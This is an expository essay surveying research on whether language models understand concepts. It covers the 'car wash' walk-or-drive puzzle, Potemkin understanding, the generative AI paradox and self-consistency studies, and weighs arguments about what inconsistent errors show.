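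Wu and colleagues then retested four of the models on requests where the first answer had shown some awareness of the problem but gone along with the user anyway. When they pointed out the problem, or asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, more than 90 per cent of the new answers were right. They conclude that the failure is one of "elicitation, not competence". But the retest excluded cases where the first answer showed no awareness of the problem, which made up 29 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Missing knowledge could explain some of those.

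A second explanation is that the models know the car must be there but often follow the heuristic "short distance, so walk" instead. This would explain why the answer depends on the distance, and why it can change between sessions when the two influences are nearly balanced. It also fits what Li and colleagues found when they wrote 19 scenarios in three versions, with a strong, medium or weak misleading cue. Average accuracy rose from 70 to 76 to 84 per cent as the cue weakened. In Jo's first study, about 70 per cent of the failures involved treating the question purely as one about distance.

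A third possibility is that "walk" is a reasonable guess about an odd question. People who intend to take their car to a car wash don't usually ask whether to walk there, so perhaps the car is already there, or the user only wants to check the queue. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a social media user who called the question a "stupid and unclear example". Some people thought the chatbot should have asked what the user meant. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, replied that this "would get annoying really quickly".

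The human results give this explanation some support, since 28.5 per cent of people also chose "walk". The car wash scenario also seems to have failed a quality check. Li and colleagues had people vet their scenarios for a later test and dropped 15 that still failed after a rewrite, including the one with the car wash's code. The checks covered naturalness and the raters' confidence as well as agreement on the answer, so the failure doesn't show that people disagreed about whether to drive.

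Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in only six of 20 trials even when the details Jo gave it included that the user was at home with the car in the driveway. If the models had failed because they assumed the car was already at the car wash, this information should have solved the problem. Models that answered "walk" also tended to write about saving fuel and protecting the environment, not about a car that was already there. The heuristic therefore explains the failures best, at least in the models that could correct themselves. A weak grasp of why the car matters would make models follow the heuristic more often, so the first two explanations can both be partly right.

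### After the question became famous

Later models usually answer the original question correctly. In a later Opper session, published as *I want to wash my car*, all six models chose "drive". Two of them, Kimi K2.5 and Sonar Pro, had been right only five and four times out of ten in the first test. But one answer from each is weak evidence of improvement, because at their earlier rates there was a 20 per cent chance that both would be right.

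Sonar Pro also had help with its new answer, because it can search the web and could find articles about the puzzle while answering. Its answer included the claims that most AI models fail this "car wash test" and that Claude Opus 4.6 is one of the few that pass.

Newer models can also learn the answer from training text that discusses the puzzle. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, told IBM that the question no longer works as a challenge because it is on Reddit and has "been learned". But a model can seem to recognise the puzzle without having seen it before. In the later session, Claude Opus 4.6 called it "a classic lateral-thinking question", but the model had already been right ten times out of ten within days of the Mastodon post, too soon for the post to have been in its training text. It may have recognised only the type of puzzle.

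A wrong answer to the famous question still shows a failure, but a correct one may come from memory or a web search rather than reasoning. New questions of the same kind reduce this problem. Tang (2026) wrote several for *BrainBench*, including whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street, and whether to walk or sail to a repair dock when your boat needs fixing. Eight models answered an average of 40 per cent of these questions correctly. Two older ones, GPT-4o and its smaller version, got none right, so the other six averaged about 53 per cent.

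The test had only five questions of this type, and the number of trials is unclear. Tang reports ten runs of each of the test's 100 questions but only 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs per question. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best across all 100 questions. It got 80.3 per cent of its answers right and answered 74 per cent of the questions correctly every time. Extended thinking added only about three percentage points.

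Even with new questions, a model could succeed by always choosing the more cautious option. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ in one detail. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp removes the need for a vehicle. Similarly, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at a nearby car wash can walk there, so a model that has memorised "drive" would get that version wrong. The researchers measured how well models adjust their answers with

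S = P(cautious option when needed) − P(cautious option when not needed)

A model that always adjusts correctly scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores 0. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time it was needed, but also 18 per cent of the time when it wasn't, so it scored 0.82. The people who had checked the scenarios scored 0.87, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had used those people's judgements to choose the scenarios.

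The original mistake also persisted in some models. When an object had to be at the destination, the ten models chose correctly in 73 per cent of trials on average, compared with at least 92 per cent for other kinds of requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right when an object had to be there, but GPT-5.4, which had chosen "drive" in Opper's later session, was right only 47 per cent of the time. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models answered "drive" in 46 per cent of trials on average.

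The pairs also give reason to doubt simple fixes. Wu and colleagues found that telling two models to check first whether a task was feasible made them much better at spotting impossible requests. But all the requests in the test were impossible, so it couldn't show whether the models had also started to mistake possible requests for impossible ones. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering. It then chose the cautious option about as often as before when caution was needed, and five percentage points more often when it wasn't.

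## Can a model define a concept correctly and fail to use it?

Some of the models that gave the wrong advice about the car wash could still state the fact that made it wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar mismatch by asking models to define a concept and then use it.

In the best-known example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to supply the last word of the third line in an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". It then correctly answered that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. (The second and fourth lines ended in "frost" and "lost", which sound a little like "soft", so GPT-4o may have matched the wrong lines.) The researchers argue that no person would give this combination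 of answers, which they call *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

### Why exams work for people

In this framework, a concept is a set of rules for sorting examples. "Haiku" is a concept because its rules separate haikus from other poems, while Lincoln's year of birth is only a fact because it doesn't sort anything.

Let X be the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function f: X → {0, 1} that labels each piece valid (1) or invalid (0). Only one interpretation, f*, is correct, and someone who understands the concept has f = f*.

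No examiner could check every poem, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that rules out all of these human misunderstandings. Anyone who interprets the concept in one of the ways people do, and who answers every question in the keystone correctly, must have the correct interpretation (f = f*).

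As an invented example, suppose that people misread "haiku" in only three ways, and that an examiner can ask whether particular poems are haikus:

| Interpretation of "haiku" | Accepts a 5-8-5 poem | Accepts a 6-5-6 poem | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | No | No | Yes |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | Yes | No | No |
| Any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
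| Any three lines with 17 syllables in total | No | Yes | Yes |
| No poem is a haiku | No | No | No |

The 5-8-5 and 6-5-6 poems together form a keystone for people, because anyone with one of the three human misreadings would get at least one of the poems wrong. Neither poem would be enough alone. But a model that rejected every poem, as in the last row, would pass the test and then fail on a real haiku. The examiner didn't guard against this misreading because no person has it. In the paper's terms, the model has potemkin understanding, and each example it gets wrong is a potemkin.

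Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people are valid tests of models if models misread concepts in the same ways as people do. It would be enough for models to misread concepts only in ways that people also do. Even without this assumption, a model that gets 95 per cent of a random sample of exam questions right should do about as well on other questions from the same exam. But its score doesn't show that it can do anything else with the subject, which is usually what people want to know.

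The framework fits models imperfectly because a function always classifies a given example the same way. A model that accepts a poem in one session and rejects it in the next has no single interpretation in this sense. The definition is also very strict, since one misclassified example makes f differ from f*. Few people would meet that standard except on the simplest concepts.

### Seven models and 32 concepts

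The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They chose 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, all from 2024 or early 2025. The models defined the concepts correctly in 211 of 224 cases (94.2 per cent).

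The models then had to classify, generate and edit examples. To classify, they judged whether an example fitted the concept. To generate, they wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as using dialogue and including the word "gravity". To edit, they changed or completed an example so that it did or didn't fit.

The "potemkin rate" is the share of these tasks a model failed for concepts it had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classifying figure needs care, because a model that guesses whether an example fits will be right half the time. The researchers therefore doubled the error rate, so that a score of 1 means chance. The models actually misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples. The other two figures are not doubled, so the models really did fail 40 per cent of those tasks. (One table in the conference version gives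 0.44 as the overall classifying rate, but the seven models listed above it average 0.55.)

The difficulty varied a good deal between subjects. These are simple averages of the seven models' results, with the doubling of the classifying scores undone:

| Subject | Failed at classifying | Failed at generating | Failed at editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
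| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory was the easiest subject for classifying and by far the hardest for generating, while psychological biases were the hardest for classifying and the easiest for generating. If the models had simply failed to grasp certain concepts, we would expect the same subjects to be hard in every task. The overall editing rate mainly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 editing judgements.

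### What the failures could mean

Some of the tasks require much more than understanding the concept. In one game theory task, the model had to produce a three-by-three table of pay-offs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes in which no player can do better without another doing worse. A student could understand Pareto optimality and still miscount the outcomes. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generating task in game theory, but Gemini misclassified only about 18 per cent of the game theory examples. In poetry, a model may know how many syllables a line of a haiku needs and still miscount them, because it reads tokens rather than sounds.

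Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, and some of their examples are hard to blame on the task. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. But when asked for a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gave an impossible length instead of one between 5 and 9. It also defined "uncle" correctly, then wrongly identified an uncle and nephew in a family of two brothers, their mother, her daughter and one brother's wife.

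These examples show that such mistakes happen, but not how often. Neither triangles nor uncles is among the 32 concepts in the main experiment, and the appendix contains further mistakes that the researchers picked because people typically wouldn't make them. Measuring the difference between people and models would require giving people the same tasks. The generating tasks also used only one response per model and concept, so a random slip looks the same as a systematic error.

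The lack of a human comparison is one of the main complaints in *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post points out that students often memorise definitions to pass exams without being able to use them. If so, a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in people, and the gap between defining a concept and applying it isn't unique to models.

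Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a correct definition may be too little evidence of understanding, as when a student recites the quadratic formula. They simulated larger keystones, which combined a definition with up to four correct classifications, and counted a model as understanding a concept if it then answered ten further questions correctly. The share of cases meeting this standard rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added. They call the gain modest, but the share more than doubled, and the standard is strict. A model with an independent 91 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 39 per cent of the time. The simulation tested only models, so it doesn't answer the objection about people.

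Another complaint in the post is about the labels for psychological biases. The classifying examples were 40 Reddit posts from a forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Psychologists hired through the freelance site Upwork judged whether each writer showed certain biases, and the majority view of three psychologists became the right answer. In one example, a 19-year-old man worries because his girlfriend guards her phone and seldom talks about herself. The psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the assumption that other people act mainly from selfish motives. Reasonable people could disagree about this, but three yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, even when the case is doubtful.

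The results suggest that disputed labels mattered. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the psychologists in about 41 per cent of cases but misclassified only 9 per cent of the game theory examples, where the right answer follows from the mathematics. Most models were also good at writing examples of the biases. But this doesn't excuse their errors in the other subjects, and the LessWrong post accepts that the study is some evidence that models generalise badly. The post also understates the failures. It objects that doubling makes the figures look larger, but then halves all of them, including the generating and editing rates, which were never doubled.

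### Models that judge their own examples

A model might fail these tasks because it has a wrong but stable interpretation of a concept, or because it has several conflicting ones. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five valid and five invalid examples of each concept. In separate sessions, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether each one fit the concept. A model might offer "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) and later deny that they are one. This differs from contradictions between reworded questions because the model is judging its own output.

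The researchers double the share of examples on which a model disagreed with itself, as before, and call the result incoherence. A score of 0 means that the model always agreed with itself, and 1 means that it agreed as often as it would by chance. Scores ranged from 0.02 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which disagreed with itself on 1 per cent of the examples, to 0.64 for GPT-4o, which did so on 32 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62, and no other model scored above 0.18.

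The paper concludes that models hold conflicting representations of the same idea. This fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it can't explain most of the other models' failures. DeepSeek-R1's answers were inconsistent for only about 2 per cent of the examples it wrote, yet it misclassified about 24 per cent of the researchers' examples. Consistently misunderstanding a concept would produce this pattern, but so would disputed labels or a tendency to write examples that are easy to judge.

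Another version of the test needs no expert labels. When a model correctly answered a question from the general-knowledge test MMLU, Mancoridis and colleagues had it write five related questions, answer them and grade the answers. The model also graded altered answers to which it had tried to add a subtle error. Its grades differed from the expected ones 31 per cent of the time, or 0.62 after doubling.

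The researchers describe this figure as a lower bound because the test misses mistakes when a model accepts its own wrong answer. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection must be wrong. In one case, Claude correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong.

But an unexpected grade doesn't always mean the model has misunderstood the concept. The model was instructed to pass an answer only if the reasoning was completely correct, so a strict grader could reject a right answer over a detail. An attempt to add a subtle error could also leave the answer correct. Reasoning models were more coherent about their own examples but did no better here, with o3-mini scoring 0.66 and GPT-4o 0.46 (higher is worse). This result puzzled the LessWrong author, but problems such as strict grading and failed attempts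 to add errors might explain it.

### The generative AI paradox

The suspicion that models write better than they understand is older than the potemkin study. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by West and colleagues, starts from the observation that people nearly always need some understanding of a subject before they can produce expert work in it. Models learn to reproduce expert work directly, so their ability to produce it might run ahead of their understanding. With *g* for how well someone generates answers to a task *t*, and *u* for how well they show understanding of it, the hypothesis is:

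g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

If a person and a model write equally good answers, the person should understand the task better by at least a fairly large margin, ε.

In one of their two tests of understanding, West and colleagues asked people and models to pick the right response from several candidates. On 10 of 13 sets of language tasks, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 beat people at writing responses but did worse than people at picking them; both models did so on seven. When GPT-4 had to choose the right summary of an article, it scored 100 per cent if the other summaries were obviously unrelated, but 19 per cent if they were subtly wrong.

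In the other test, models answered questions about text they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. People who read the models' texts answered more of these questions correctly than the models did. But the researchers assumed, without testing it, that people could answer such questions about their own writing, so this comparison has much the same gap as the potemkin study.

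They suggest another possible cause besides the training goal of reproducing text. A model learns from many authors at once, which may favour text that is typical of its kind over text whose details stay consistent.

On some tasks, however, models judge answers better than they write them. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose such tasks for *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*. One was to turn a sentence into an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. The model gave a high probability to a short email with only a few placeholders, although when asked, it judged that this email didn't follow the instruction.

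Rodriguez and colleagues also explain why a consistent writer and judge needn't give answers the same scores. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct, but a speaker will use the first far more often. To allow for this, they compare how likely a model is to give an answer *y* when asked for a correct one, p_G(y), with how likely it is to give *y* when asked for an incorrect one, p_G′(y). If p_V(y) is the probability it assigns to *y* being correct, an ideally consistent speaker would satisfy

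p_V(y) / (1 − p_V(y)) = r · p_G(y) / p_G′(y)

The factor *r* compares how readily the speaker uses the wording when they think it is wrong with how readily they use it when they think it is right. Rodriguez and colleagues treat *r* as 1.

Suppose a model is asked for a noble gas and answers "helium" 40 per cent of the time and "oganesson" 0.1 per cent. When asked for something that *isn't* a noble gas, it answers "helium" 0.4 per cent of the time and "oganesson" 0.001 per cent. Both ratios are 100 to 1, so the model should assign a probability of about 99 per cent to each being a noble gas. Naming helium far more often than oganesson is therefore not a sign of inconsistency.

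The researchers then used the corrected scores to train models to rank answers in the same order when writing as when judging. When writing, the models became better at favouring right answers over wrong ones, by up to 7.3 percentage points more than with the best earlier method, and their judging didn't get worse. At least some of the original gap therefore arose because the models, when writing, didn't use knowledge they had.

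### Later models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the define-then-apply experiment on the models of late 2025 and 2026. In the closest follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to judge their own output on 491 concepts. They scored full agreement as 1 and chance as 0, the reverse of the earlier incoherence score. For a yes-or-no judgement, their score equals 1 minus the earlier one.

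Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.91 when it judged its own valid examples and 0.74 when it judged its invalid ones. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69. On the earlier scale, where lower is better, these scores would lie between 0.09 and 0.31, much better than the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. But GPT-4o also came close to full agreement on several tests of this kind in the new study, so much of the apparent progress may be due to the new study's different concepts and prompts.

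Other tests were harder. In one, a model had to alter a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve the altered question. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31. With so few trials, neither score is clearly better than chance. It isn't clear from the scores whether the models failed to alter the questions correctly or to solve them.

Self-consistency was also a poor guide to reliability. More self-consistent models tended to repeat more medical mistakes from a doctor-checked collection, even after Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted for the models' scores on a medical exam. This pattern appeared only across the ten models; within a single model, consistency about a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. The link also became much weaker when they left out one of the 12 tests, which measured whether a model would endorse its own incomplete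 reasoning. A model that endorses whatever it has written will look consistent on many such tests and also miss its own errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this habit from consistency.

Other recent work still finds a gap between describing a strategy and acting on it, at least in smaller models. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) uses a simulated market in which rival firms choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in 19 to 33 per cent of cases, depending on the set-up, but acted correctly in only one case out of 135. In one set-up, the newer GPT-5-mini described a correct strategy in 26 per cent of cases and acted correctly in 26 per cent, which the study counts as closing the gap. But the results also imply that it failed to act correctly in more than half of the cases where it had described the right strategy. The two rates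 were equal only because it also acted correctly in some cases where its description was wrong.

A model that can write a good definition may fail to recognise one, so even a correct definition may be weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models showed good knowledge of the terms and detected terms used in the wrong context. But they were unreliable at judging definitions, missing omissions in some and rejecting others that were correct.

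The most encouraging result comes from *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), which tested whether agents could discover how something works in the video game Minecraft and then use that knowledge. The leading models' gap in applying knowledge was "rapidly shrinking", and a growing share of their remaining difficulty was in working out what they needed to find out.

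## Do inconsistent errors show that a model does not understand?

People who think language models don't understand what they write often point to errors like the ones about the car wash and the ABAB poem. They rarely spell out the argument, but it seems to be this:

1. Anyone who understands a subject answers questions about it consistently, apart from slips.
2. Language models answer inconsistently, and their errors are too frequent or too strange to be slips.
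3. Therefore, language models don't understand the subjects they write about.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but only for subjects on which the model gives inconsistent answers. For example, a model that contradicts itself about ferry timetables may still understand the French subjunctive.

It's reasonable to expect consistency from someone who understands. If you understand how the days and departure times in a timetable fit together, you can use that same understanding to work out whether you will catch the last boat and whether you have missed it. The Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) reports that Vafa, a co-author of the potemkin study, is looking for evidence that AI systems reliably have consistent "world models", meaning internal pictures of how some part of the world works. The article equates this with understanding. Vafa thought that language models' world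 models in mid-2025 were "lacking", but that researchers could improve them once they knew how to measure them.

The argument is stronger when it rests on which questions a model gets wrong rather than how many, because people make plenty of errors too. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives examples from older systems. Machines that easily solved college mathematics problems could fail to add up seven ones, and a program that beat the world's best quiz players placed Toronto in the United States. Newer models show similar contrasts. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that an amateur, Liam Price, used ChatGPT to solve a mathematical problem that had been open for 60 years, and that the main logical breakthrough came from the model. This was within months of chatbots advising people to walk to the car wash.

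No person who could do a hard task would fail an easy one that it builds on. Suppose a student hands in a perfect solution to a difficult integral and then can't add two fractions. The examiner will suspect that the student copied the solution. People learn fractions on the way to calculus, so the failure removes the examiner's reason for thinking that the student understands calculus. In the same way, a model's errors on easy tasks cast doubt on its successes on hard ones.

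How much doubt an error on an easy task casts on a model's understanding depends on why the task is easy. The error is stronger evidence against understanding when the task is part of something the model has just done, as adding fractions is part of doing integrals. GPT-4o made this kind of error when it stated the rule for the sides of a triangle and then broke it. Getting a car to a car wash, however, isn't part of number theory. People find it easy because they have spent their lives moving themselves and other things around, and a number theorist who couldn't do it would be very strange only because number theorists have had that practice too.

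### Competence and performance

Whether an error is a slip depends on what caused it. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which is how the speaker uses that knowledge. Firestone gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim", but something else interfered. People also lose track of sentences with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory. But someone who speaks only English can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they don't know the language.

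Almost everyone fails to understand a sentence, every time, if its clauses are nested deeply enough, though they know the grammar. So even a systematic error doesn't necessarily show that knowledge is missing, and a model that gives the wrong answer ten times out of ten may still have the competence to answer correctly.

Psychologists have found ways to tell whether a failure comes from a lack of competence or from something else that gets in the way. Babies drop their favourite toys, which could suggest that they don't expect objects to fall. But when researchers show them an object floating in mid-air, they stare at it for longer than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, and may drop toys because they can't control their hands well. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky,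 among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, even without the need to speak, which is a reason to think that he lacked the competence.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines equally fair, with examples from image recognition:

- *Give the machine human limits.* Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a network misclassify it. Researchers looked for changes that would still fool networks that saw the picture through a simulated retina. An altered cat then looked like a dog to people too, at least when they saw it briefly.
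- *Give people the machine's limits.* A network labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but it could only choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from a short list of such labels agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
- *Give each a suitable task.* People recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks below a certain size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to get worse gradually. But researchers had chosen the patches to suit people, and when they chose patches to suit networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed too.

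Some failures remain after all three. When researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, all nine did little or no better than chance, although people find the task trivial. Firestone regards this as a deep difference between the networks and people, because neither eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers explains it.

By the same reasoning, a language model's error is a performance failure if we can name the obstacle, remove it without giving away the answer, and see the error disappear. Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice to walk to the car wash mostly fits this description. Jo corrected it in most trials by telling the model to state the task first, without adding any facts. GPT-5.4-mini's errors in logic also became much rarer when it could reason before answering. But reasoning didn't make most Qwen 3 models more consistent about obscure facts,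 so those errors look more like the failure to follow Mandarin.

Without a way to test whether an error is a performance failure, a defender could excuse any error by calling it one. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, are right that a model may fail a test because the test is bad at drawing out what the model has learned. But that possibility doesn't establish that a particular error happened this way. They also suggest asking each question several times and in several wordings, because a single output is a poor estimate of what a model can do. Doing so would show whether the test was at fault.

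Critics can also object to the test itself. When people lose track of a nested sentence, the failure is in their memory, which is separate from their knowledge of grammar. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, failed to use a fact it had. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this was the central problem for AI. He argued, as Durt, Froese and Fuchs recount in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, that the difficulty lay in knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation, not in storing millions of them. If understanding a situation includes seeing what matters in it, a model that needs a reminder to think about the task has a gap in its understanding, even if it has all the facts.

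This objection seems largely right if we treat understanding as an ability, but it doesn't show that the model understood nothing. The model had the fact and could use it with a little help, whereas no amount of such help would let a monolingual English speaker follow Mandarin.

A wrong word sampled at random is much like a slip of the tongue only if the model had given it a very low probability, because the probabilities come from the same network that is supposed to understand the timetable.

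### How consistent are people?

Experiments on framing suggest that people can understand a subject and still answer inconsistently, contrary to what the argument assumes. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, while another had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option. Other people chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky later reported that the effect persisted even when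 the same people answered both versions within a few minutes.

Everyone in the experiment presumably understood that if 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die. But the comparison with the ferry question is imperfect, because neither programme is the right answer. The wording might sway someone who finds the choice difficult, even if they have all the facts right.

In Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether a rule is true. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4, and typically only about one in ten gets it right.

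People do far better when the rule is familiar. Griggs and Cox (1982) asked people which of four drinkers a police officer should check to enforce a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. Nearly three-quarters correctly chose the beer drinker and the under-age person. The logic is the same as with the cards. The under-age person corresponds to the 7, but people who see at once why the officer should check that person often fail to choose the 7.

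There are two ways to interpret this. Perhaps people understand "if" and the abstract cards somehow get in the way, in which case understanding doesn't guarantee consistency. Or perhaps they understand rules about drinking but haven't fully grasped the general logic. Then inconsistency does show a lack of understanding, but people have the same problem. Critics can choose either interpretation, but they should apply the same one to GPT-5.4-mini, which had particular trouble with questions labelled as contrapositives. (Choosing the 7 requires the contrapositive of the rule about vowels.)

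Van Dijk and colleagues observe that people are prone to misapplying heuristics and making formal errors, and that we don't usually conclude from this that they can't think. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging other minds against an inflated view of human competence. For example, without the 10,000 human answers to the car wash question, most people would probably have assumed that everyone gets it right.

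But we have some reason to be more lenient with people. When someone fails the card task, we know a great deal about what else they can do, such as hold down a job or find their way home. We also know roughly which mistakes people make, which is why an exam with a few well-chosen questions is informative. Researchers know less of this about models, so a single strange error may reasonably change their opinion more. Human inconsistency shows that the first premise is too strong as stated, but not that models' errors are harmless.

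### Degrees of understanding

The first premise is more plausible if understanding comes in degrees, so that the better someone understands a subject, the more consistently they should give right answers about it. But the conclusion is then weaker, because a model that is right about the ferry in 73 per cent of sessions may understand the timetable imperfectly rather than not at all.

Van Dijk and colleagues describe thought as a continuum and point out that people who excel at logic may be terrible composers. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026), the blogger Andy Masley says that he can't think as Einstein could, but that this doesn't mean he can't think. Van Dijk and colleagues also suggest looking at a model's confidence, since knowing that it was 51 per cent confident in a wrong answer is more informative than knowing only that it was wrong.

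Understanding can be divided too finely by subject, though. A defender might say that a model understands travel to a coffee shop, and also travel to a car wash, but only when the car wash is more than two kilometres away. This describes the model's answers correctly, but the "subject" is now just a list of cases the model happens to get right, and understanding was supposed to mean seeing how the cases are connected.

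Mitchell and Krakauer draw a comparison from the history of astronomy. Ptolemy described the movements of the planets with epicycles, circles that turn on other circles. Kepler replaced them with ellipses, and Newton then explained the orbits through gravity. Mitchell and Krakauer see this move towards compact models based on causes as typical of human understanding. A language model might instead resemble Ptolemy's system, predicting well through a vast number of separate adjustments. We would expect such a model to do well on familiar cases and to make errors where a small change makes the usual adjustment wrong.

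The car wash errors fit this description, since a rule about short distances works for nearly every other errand. But we can't tell from the answers alone which kind of mechanism produced them.

### Weighing successes and failures

Both sides tend to explain away results they don't like. Sceptics attribute successes to memory or shortcuts, while defenders attribute failures to bad prompts or old models. Either explanation can be correct. In the newsletter post *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, Melanie Mitchell describes a system that seemed to recognise skin cancer in photographs. It had partly learned to look for a ruler, because photographs of malignant tumours were more likely to include one.

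Mitchell and Krakauer describe a language model, BERT, that did almost as well as people on a test of arguments. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model had to choose whether the argument assumes that stealing a car is a felony or that it isn't. Researchers found that words such as "not" in the possible answers helped to predict the right one, and they suspected that BERT was using these words as a shortcut. When they changed the test so that the words no longer helped, BERT's score fell almost to the level of guessing. We should test failures in the same way, by removing a suspected obstacle and checking whether the model then succeeds.

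The arithmetic of evidence also requires one rule for both. A result counts in favour of understanding if it is more likely when the model understands than when it doesn't, and the ratio of the two probabilities tells us how much it counts. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Result | Probability if the model understands | Probability if it doesn't | Effect on the odds of understanding |
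|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer about the ferry | 95% | 50% | 1.9 times higher |
| Wrong answer about the ferry | 5% | 50% | 10 times lower |
| Solves a famous open problem | 10% | 0.01% | 1,000 times higher |
| Fails to solve it | 90% | 99.99% | Slightly lower |

With these figures, a wrong answer to an easy question is stronger evidence than a right one, because we expected the right one anyway. For a very hard problem, a right answer is the stronger evidence. This is why critics prefer easy questions and defenders prefer hard ones, and both preferences are reasonable. Nine right answers and one wrong one about different timetables would multiply the odds of understanding by about 32 (1.9⁹ × 0.1) if the answers are independent. If one shortcut produced all nine right answers, they would be much weaker evidence.

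The probabilities in each column must add up to 100 per cent, so it is impossible to discount only the right answers or only the wrong ones. Suppose a defender claims that a model that understands ferries would still get half of these questions wrong because of bad prompts. Guessing would also get half wrong, so neither right nor wrong answers would be evidence of whether the model understands. Or suppose a sceptic claims that a model could use shortcuts to get 95 per cent right without understanding anything. A model that understood would get the same share right, so again neither kind of answer would be evidence.

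The person asking the questions can also bias the results. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". In a friendly conversation, a user compares the model with ordinary people and is easily satisfied. An expert who probes it may compare it with an ideal person who has every feature of intelligence. Dawkins's two days with Claude were closer to friendly conversation, and the collections of trick questions are closer to aggressive probing. An ordinary person would do well in friendly conversation but might well fail under aggressive probing.

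### Where researchers disagree

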